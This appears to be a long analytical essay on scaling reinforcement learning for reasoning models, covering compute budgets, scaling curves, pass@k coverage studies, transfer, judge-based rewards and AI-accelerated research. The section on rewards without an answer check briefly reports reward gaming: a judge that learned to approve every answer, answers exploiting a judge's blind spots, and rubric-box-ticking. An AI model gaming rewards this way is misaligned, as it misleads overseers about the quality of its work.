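Ord estimates that the step in each row produces the same improvement, equivalent to tripling the tokens per answer. The step in the second row increases total training compute by 9%, while the step in the fourth multiplies it by 5.5. Ord thought that by November 2025 developers had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which gains from reinforcement learning would no longer be cheap.

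Developers may still have reason to spend more on reinforcement learning after spending on the two kinds of training is equal, though, because better training can save money on answers. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much would cost an extra $900 million. If the model then needs only a third of the tokens for the same performance, running costs fall by two-thirds, so the training pays for itself if those costs would otherwise exceed $1.35 billion over the model's life. A large company could easily reach that. The next tenfold increase would cost an extra $9 billion and pay for itself only if running costs would otherwise exceed $13.5 billion, so the argument for more training weakens quickly on these assumptions.

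The best public evidence that a developer had reached the fourth row comes from Grok 4. A chart at its July 2025 launch showed bars for pre-training and reinforcement learning that looked about equal. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a 200,000-chip cluster, with more than ten times as much compute as before. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI gave the increase over Grok 3 as tenfold. For comparison, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning had used only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training.

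xAI's equal bars for reinforcement learning and pre-training might not mean equal numbers of operations. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which leaves more of a chip's capacity idle than pre-training does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes, in its cost estimates for other developers, that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pre-training. If xAI's bars measured chip time, reinforcement learning would have used half as many operations as pre-training at the middle of those ranges. The cost would still be the same, because a developer pays for the chips whether or not they are fully used.

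Other developers were probably further behind. xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed, according to R&D World, that the company had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as any rival model. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, those rivals could still increase theirs tenfold before reaching Grok 4's level.

### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that Ord had read his slopes from a few points on a chart without numbers. Ord found a later version of the chart with relative values that confirm the hundredfold range, so the missing numbers are now a smaller problem. The absolute amounts are still secret, and both of OpenAI's training curves cover a single mathematics exam.

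A more important objection is that the slope depends on how well the training works. Epoch AI points to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI doubled the slope of o1's training line, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000, and training would be as effective as longer thinking. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI could do this. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, and it has probably improved its methods and training problems since.

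Methods can also become more efficient without making the slope steeper. xAI says it made Grok 4's training six times as efficient. On the o3 chart, six times as much effective compute would add about 12 points. That gain is useful, but each such improvement provides it only once.

In explaining why reinforcement learning scales poorly, Ord connects the flat slope to his estimate that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each FLOP of reinforcement learning as from pre-training. A commenter on the essay replied that a constant disadvantage can't make a slope flatter. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much compute to reach every score, its line would shift right by four factors of ten on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, but each tenfold increase in compute would still add the same number of points. The line would be flatter only if the disadvantage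 grew during training.

Longer attempts could increase the compute each training step uses. If the length of an attempt increases in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score depends on the number of steps, this halves the slope. A developer could reduce the effect by limiting the length of attempts, so the flat slope may be partly a result of how OpenAI trained o1 rather than a fixed property of reinforcement learning.

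Longer thinking can't always replace more training. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before at any length of thinking.

### Controlled experiments

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, tested how performance grows when researchers know exactly how much compute they use. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers measured progress on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve,

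R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R(C) is the score after compute C, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the score starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The last column gives values from a straight line drawn through the first three points on a logarithmic scale.

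| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 56% | 56% |
| 200,000 | 60% | 73% |

A researcher who stopped at 20,000 GPU-hours couldn't tell the two apart. OpenAI's straight lines for o1 could therefore be the middle of such a curve, as Ord also assumes.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and then continuing the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's run, and the model's scores followed it up to 45,000. These were the largest runs in the study, but a cluster of 200,000 chips like Grok 4's could do 100,000 GPU-hours of work in half an hour, ignoring differences between the chips.

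The curve distinguishes changes that raise the ceiling from those that only help the model approach it sooner. In the first round of tests, doing the last layer's arithmetic more precisely changed the ceiling most, raising it from 52% to 61%. The precision matters because the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Changing the training objective also raised the ceiling substantially. One of the better objectives keeps tokens that GRPO's clipping would exclude from the update, but limits their influence.

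Allowing longer attempts also raised the ceiling on performance. When the researchers increased the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but later overtook the version with the shorter limit. Larger batches of attempts had a similar effect. A developer who chose between methods after a short test could therefore pick the one that does worse in a long training run.

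Other changes mostly affected speed. For example, generating attempts continuously, instead of waiting for each batch to finish, reduced chips' idle time but barely changed the ceiling. Different ways of scaling the advantages had little effect on speed or the ceiling.

The division between choices that raise the ceiling and choices that speed up learning is not always clear. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then tested versions that each left one out. Most of these versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in learning more slowly. Even the more precise arithmetic hardly mattered for the 8-billion-weight model once the other improvements were in place, although it still helped the larger model. A higher ceiling also makes the middle of the curve steeper, so the steep slope Epoch AI noticed may partly reflect the higher ceiling.

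These ceilings apply to one model and one set of problems. The extra compute went into repeating the same problems, so the flattening shows what happens when a developer adds compute without new problems. A better starting model can perform much better. The larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes the results easier to predict. With small batches, the score on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on other benchmarks stopped improving, so steady gains on problems like the training ones don't guarantee gains elsewhere.

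### How far the curves can be extended

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the predictions on a wider range of tasks. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler log-linear law,

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C / C_ref),

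where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b is the gain for each equal step on the logarithmic scale. This law has no ceiling, so it must fail eventually for any score that can't exceed 100%.

They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and a fairly small set of programming problems levelled off and stayed closer to the S-shaped curve.

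Predictions over this range were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all benchmarks. They were much less reliable for programming and planning, even though one of the models had trained on programming problems. This is a serious limitation for forecasts of AI progress, which usually concern work outside the training set and increases of far more than twofold.

Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for caution. In their simplified account, reinforcement learning changes the probability that a model chooses a workable strategy for a problem. They prove that either law can approximate this process to within 1% if that probability rises by no more than 30 percentage points, but the proof doesn't guarantee accuracy outside the fitted range. It also assumes a single training problem and a model that already has the necessary strategies, so it explains why simple curves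 fit so well but doesn't show where a real model's ceiling is.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers can't reliably estimate the ceiling until a run is long enough to approach it. In its experiments, models that predicted text better after pre-training also scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and this relationship became more consistent with more reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studied agents in a game-like environment called Craftax, also supports caution. It found that fitted laws could predict results at 10 to 100 times the compute, but that no single log-linear law held throughout training.

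### Training budgets in 2026

In 2026, developers reported continued gains from reinforcement learning but disclosed little about the compute required. Charts in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) show the model's success rate on its training problems rising log-linearly with reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on problems it hadn't seen rising smoothly. Meta measured the training in steps, not FLOP, and didn't disclose how much compute it used. If later steps involved longer attempts, they also used more compute, so the charts can't show how many points a tenfold increase in compute would add.

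The same post complicates Ord's view that gains from reinforcement learning mostly require longer answers. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during training. On tests such as the AIME, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by writing more. Training can therefore save run-time compute as well as make more of it useful. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's August announcement that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2, but it too gives no amount.

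Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on an existing base model for Composer 1.5, using more compute than the base model's pre-training had taken. If this second-hand account from a marketing company's blog is accurate, it shows that so much reinforcement learning can be worthwhile for a specialised product, but not that a company training the largest models could afford to do the same.

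Besides compute, developers are also paying for environments, the simulated tasks and software in which models practise. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. New environments could raise the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found with a fixed set of problems.

Josh You had expected growth in reasoning compute to slow during 2026, once it caught up with total training compute. At the o3 chart's rate of 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, growing a thousandfold a year would add about 46 points annually, while growing fourfold would add only 9. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown up to June 2026.

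By then, the expected cause of a slowdown was therefore partly visible in Grok 4's training, but the slowdown was not. Leading developers may still have had room to increase reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute was growing faster than the world's and would continue to in 2026. Final training runs also use less than half of companies' research and development compute, so a company can enlarge one by running fewer experiments.

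Other sources of progress may also have made up for weaker growth in reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's gains over 18 months came entirely from post-training on one base model, and the company has since fixed its problems with pre-training. Better base models would add to progress directly and make reinforcement learning more productive. Without figures for the 2026 training runs, outsiders can't tell how much each source contributed.

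Compute could still become a limit later. Epoch AI expects that the leading companies may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. After that, they could expand their compute only about as fast as the world builds new capacity, which would make each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning harder.

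## Whether the training adds new abilities and how far they carry over

In tests on small open models, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. It less often enables the model to solve new problems, and it often leaves the model unable to solve some that it could solve before. Gains from training on mathematics and code carry over to only some other tasks.

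Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities affects how long it can keep contributing to progress. If it only draws out what a base model can already do, the base model limits the gains, and developers get one jump per base model. If it adds abilities, the training can raise that limit.

### The pass@k test

Researchers usually investigate this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

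pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model's score on a benchmark is its average success rate across all the problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves the first 5% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
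| 8 | 21% | 50% |
| 32 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model performs ten times as well with one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can solve at most one. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

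pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 50%.

### Fewer problems solved after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For mathematics, they mainly tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The programming and image models had 7 or 14 billion. Each model typically got 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

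The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them in almost every comparison. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

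In a controlled experiment, researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
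| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss of coverage came after step 150. Over the same steps, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the new ones. Part of the loss may therefore come from training too long on too few problems, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

One reason to expect some narrowing is that GRPO can only reinforce solutions the model already finds at least occasionally. Yue and colleagues point out that there are so many possible texts that the model can find successes only near what pre-training taught it to write. Distillation doesn't have this limit, because the solutions come from another model. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model distilled from R1 had higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

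Lucky guesses could distort these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that base models often reach right answers by flawed reasoning. It proposes a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if the chain of thought is also correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning. However, a model with only 8 billion weights judged the chains, and it makes mistakes.

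Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that base models might reach right answers by guessing. They read the chains of thought behind right answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems the base model could solve, and found at least one sound chain for 24 of them. They also found that base models led in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore can't easily explain that lead, though it may exaggerate the one in mathematics.

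### Training for longer

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA objected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. According to Yao and colleagues, NVIDIA's ProRL paper (2025) reports that longer training lets a model reach new kinds of solution. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained the ProRL models. The company started with the smallest model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, which has 1.5 billion weights. It trained this model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions.

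GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference copy can eventually stop a model from improving. The NVIDIA team therefore replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model whenever progress stalled. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

Those gains don't show whether coverage grew. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing thousands of attempts on most problems. The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. If these differences were only sampling luck, gains and losses should be about equal, so the net loss is probably real.

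The averages hide large differences between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts both before and after training. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the original scored 40%. On three other puzzles, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead however many attempts the researchers allowed. So training widened coverage on a few tasks, mostly outside mathematics.

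Even the long ProRL run plateaued after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (2025) restarted progress by generating 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. With 512 attempts, even a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries nearly always yields a success to learn from. The improvement over running the old method for longer was small, at 0.6 points in both mathematics and programming.

### One process with two stages

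Yao and colleagues argue that shrinking and growing coverage are successive stages of the same training. In simplified form, the average push that GRPO gives to an option v is proportional to

π(v) × (r(v) − r̄),

where π(v) is the probability that the model chooses v, r(v) is the average reward that follows, and r̄ is the average over all options. The table applies this to three ways of starting a solution, with invented numbers.

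| First step | Success rate | Probability early on | Push early on | Probability later | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 60% | 50% | +0.121 | 98% | +0.002 |
| Poor method | 10% | 49% | −0.126 | 1% | −0.005 |
| Rare but better method | 90% | 1% | +0.005 | 1% | +0.003 |

Early on, training reinforces the familiar method more than 20 times as strongly as the better, rarer one. Once the model uses the familiar method almost every time, that method is no better than average, and training reinforces the rare one more strongly. Coverage might therefore shrink at first and grow with prolonged training. But the reinforcement of the rare method stays tiny, and if the model almost never tries that method, training has nothing to reinforce.

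The evidence for this order of events is weak. Wu and colleagues found the reverse on two benchmarks, where coverage rose during training and then ended below its starting level. The theory also mainly treats a solution as a single choice, while a real chain of thought contains thousands of choices. As a practical remedy, Yao and colleagues suggest training only on the worse attempts in each group. They report that this improved accuracy and kept most of the base model's variety.

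### When better reliability becomes a new ability

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can gain an ability by becoming more reliable at skills it already has. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem about 17% of the time.

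To test this, they invented problems in four algebraic systems whose rules the models couldn't have memorised. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 problems with a single operation each, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. After training, the models could solve some multi-step problems that they couldn't solve before. Multiplying a model's success rates on the individual steps gave a good prediction of its success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some problems, including some with only one step.

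Whether this is a new ability depends on the threshold. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the success rate is below about 2.3%, a limit based on 128 attempts without a success. By that standard, a rise from 0.24% to 17% counts as a new ability. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the problem would count as already solvable under Yue and colleagues' test.

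On longer problems, the difference is more than a matter of definition. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts, too rarely for any practical amount of sampling to find a solution. At 90% a step, it would succeed about once in eight.

### Adding solutions from a teacher

The largest gain in coverage came from an experiment that combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They first had each model attempt every training problem 256 times to find the ones it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They then fine-tuned each model on the teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and applied GRPO to problems of suitable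 difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times.

Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across all five, the base models had left 538 test problems unsolved, and 226 of these became solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others.

The teacher's solutions introduced outside methods, so this gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning can discover them alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt, although DeepSeek's much smaller distilled model had scored 28.9%. The test settings may have lowered the starting models' scores, for example by cutting off long answers. If so, part of the gain could come from the models adapting to those settings.

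### Which result applies when

The results conflict partly because the researchers trained and tested their models differently. Yue and colleagues mostly trained on one kind of problem that the base model already handled fairly well. ProRL used many kinds, and its clearest gains in coverage were on puzzles. Wang and colleagues tested on problems that combined the skills they had trained, and Cai and colleagues added a teacher.

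Cheng and colleagues found that the same training method could lower or raise coverage. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, their 14-billion-weight Qwen model usually had lower coverage on mathematics benchmarks. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus programming changed coverage on a set of programming-contest problems in opposite directions. They conclude that large gains in coverage generally occur where the base model is weak.

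They also used a language model to classify the methods in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, an average of 2.66 versus 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question. For one programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually chose a much faster binary search. These methods may not be new to the base model, because a method it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time.

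None of these experiments used a frontier model, and outsiders can't repeat them on one such as GPT-5 without access to its base model. A frontier model also can't learn from a problem it never solves, so that part of the argument should apply at any size. But frontier models get far more training. Yue and colleagues' controlled run generated about 460,000 attempts, while R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million with a far larger model, and leading companies have since gone much further. Their models also practise with tools over many actions, which gives them feedback that a single answer can't provide. Yue and colleagues named larger-scale training and this kind of practice as possible ways past the limit.

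Training may cause smaller losses in larger models. Two 14-billion-weight models that Wu and colleagues tested each lost 23 of roughly 2,950 questions, while one gained 8 and the other 16. These changes are close to zero, so they give no sign that larger models gain coverage either. The small-model results are good evidence that short training on a narrow set of problems won't expand what a model can do, but weak evidence about long training on a varied and growing set.

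### How much the distinction matters

For most users, raising a success rate from 5% to 60% is as good as adding a new ability, because a right answer among 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the right one appears only 5% of the time and a wrong one appears more often.

Higher reliability also saves money when a checker is available. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a user needs 59 attempts at a 5% success rate but only four at 60%. Reliability matters even more when a task takes many actions, because an agent can't always start again after a mistake.

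Coverage matters most where a program can check the answer, as with formal proofs and well-tested code. A company may be willing to pay for thousands of attempts at an important theorem, but if the model has lost the rare approach that works, every attempt will fail. Lost coverage also leaves fewer checked solutions for training the next model. In the two-problem example, the base model would eventually produce worked solutions to both problems, while the trained model could produce only one.

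Even if the base model sets a limit, current training may be far from reaching it. In Yue and colleagues' controlled experiment, the trained model solved 28% of new problems with one attempt, while its base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Six reinforcement-learning methods all left a gap of more than 40 points. Closing such gaps could produce a long period of improvement without any new abilities, but the gain would be available only once for each base model.

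### Transfer to other tasks

Cheng and colleagues gave a Gemma model the same mathematics training as their Qwen model, then tested both on programming, knowledge, planning and general tasks. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but didn't improve its performance in every other area.

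Their theory explains how the same training can help one task and harm another. It treats solving a problem as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In the idealised limit, training keeps only the strategies that the most relevant training problems favour, in their original proportions. Suppose a model facing a new kind of task chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training favours A and B. After training, it chooses A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. Performance on the new task then rises from 30% to 37.5% if only B works, but falls from 20% to zero if only C works.

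The same rule can produce what looks like a new ability. If the favoured strategies started with a combined probability of 0.2% and one that works made up half of that, training would raise its probability from 0.1% to 50%. The theory shows how transfer could fail but doesn't predict when it will, because real models don't choose from a fixed list of strategies and training also changes how well they carry out a strategy.

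The researchers also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every task outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many, but beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. A model may be able to learn from a related model's solutions with less harm to its other skills.

A developer can depend less on transfer by training the model directly on more kinds of task, as NVIDIA did with ProRL. This broadens what the model can do, but each new field needs its own problems and its own way to check answers. ProRL's largest gain was on logic puzzles, where the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems.

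Reasoning models made only small gains in creative fiction and on GeoBench, and there was no measured speed-up on WeirdML V2. These results are consistent with the training carrying over unevenly to other tasks. Ramez Naam estimated in 2026 that models handle much shorter tasks in companies' own work than their benchmark scores imply. This also fits uneven transfer, although his estimates don't measure transfer directly.

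### Rewards without an answer check

To train on work that a program can't mark, developers usually get rewards from a judge, a model that scores each attempt. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard judging can be even for short factual answers. Asked when the novel *1984* was written, a model might answer 1949 and cite a document that correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication. A judge that only compares answers with documents would accept this answer, but it is wrong because Orwell wrote the book in 1948.

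The researchers, most of them at Tencent's WeChat, trained a judge to decide first whether each sentence matched the documents and then whether it was true. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of wrong sentences a judge flags with the share of flagged sentences that are actually wrong. If both shares were a third, the judge would score 0.33. The best version scored 0.34, compared with 0.26 for a judge trained only on whole answers. Given several answers to a question, the best version identified the worst one 37% of the time.

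When the researchers first trained the judge with reinforcement learning, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, and it became worse at finding errors than it had been after fine-tuning. About 87% of the answers in the data were correct, so a judge could earn most of the reward by approving every answer. The researchers fixed this by also rewarding the judge for catching errors and penalizing it for missing them.

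Although this judge was weak, Ma and colleagues used it, together with a second model that scored usefulness, to train a model that answers questions. They report improvements of up to 30% in correctness and 35% in usefulness. But training also reinforces any answer that exploits errors a judge consistently misses, as DeepSeek found with its reward for helpfulness.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) notes that a fixed judge of reasoning steps often becomes outdated as the model's chains of thought change during training. It instead proposes a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each attempt, that changes along with the model.

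Rubrics divide a vague judgement into smaller ones. A rubric for a legal memo might include criteria for identifying the governing statute, addressing the strongest counterargument and stating how certain the conclusion is. But a model can learn to mention every item without reasoning well about any of them, and criteria that change during training can drift away from what experts value. Scientific judgement is even harder to reward, because experts can agree that a proposed experiment is well designed but not know whether it is worth running until they see the results.

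## Whether reasoning models speed up AI research itself

AI is probably speeding up research at the companies that build it. METR attributed most of Anthropic's roughly doubled pace in 2026 to the company's own use of AI. But a doubled pace isn't necessarily the start of compounding growth. It's also unclear how much of AI's help comes from reasoning training rather than from larger models and better tools.

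### When the loop compounds

The argument that AI progress will compound is that better models do more of the work of AI research, which produces still better models that do even more of it. But each improvement also tends to be harder than the last, because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Progress compounds only if the models' help grows faster than the difficulty.

Suppose a company needs 12 months to double some measure of capability. Each doubling makes research s times as fast, but the next doubling takes d times as much work. Every doubling therefore takes d/s times as long as the one before. The table uses invented values.

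| s | d | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 12 months | 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 12 months | 16 | 21.3 | 28.4 |

If d is 1.25, progress compounds. Taken literally, the calculation implies an unlimited number of doublings within six years, so some limit must eventually break the pattern. If d is 2, progress slows down even though every new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Evidence that AI helps researchers therefore doesn't by itself show that progress compounds.

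### Why faster coding has a limited effect

Much of the help from AI has been with programming, which is only part of research. Suppose that coding takes 40% of a project's time, and that the rest goes on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding five times as fast, it takes 8% of the original time instead of 40%. The whole project takes 68% as long as before, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. In general,

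speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k),

where p is the share of time that AI affects and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Making the coding 50 times as fast would raise the overall speed-up only to 1.64, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.67. If AI helped only with coding, the loop would stall once coding was fast.

Limited compute can slow research even when researchers prepare experiments five times as fast, because they still have to wait if all the company's chips are busy. AI can help by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the original code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast as the original in April 2026. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and the code for its largest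 training runs presumably has much less room for improvement than the test code.

The formula assumes that researchers do the same projects as before, but they may also take on new ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because programming each one would have taken a day or more, but that they now try far more ideas with AI. The benefit then depends on how good the extra ideas are.

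METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to infer how much AI helps researchers from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If work other than coding had taken half of researchers' time and AI couldn't speed it up or replace it, they could at most have doubled their output, and they would have had no use for eight times as much code. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

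Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about code quality is doubtful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a discussion of Kwa's estimate, one reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Extra code of that kind is useful, but much less so than its volume suggests.

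### Trials and surveys

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial, which avoids the need to infer productivity from code, and found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. Reasoning models were already on the market, so their arrival didn't automatically make skilled programmers faster. But the trial compared work with and without AI, not reasoning models with other models, and maintaining open-source software is different from AI research.

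METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer models appeared to speed developers up substantially, but METR no longer trusts the method. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five and doesn't affect the others. If the developer withholds the first five, the trial will show no benefit, although AI would have cut the total time by a quarter. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer showed how much they got done.

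Companies can survey their staff more easily, but people judge their own productivity poorly. In May 2026, METR criticised the survey that Anthropic had used in its February Risk Report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

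Later surveys produced much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast would only double the overall speed.

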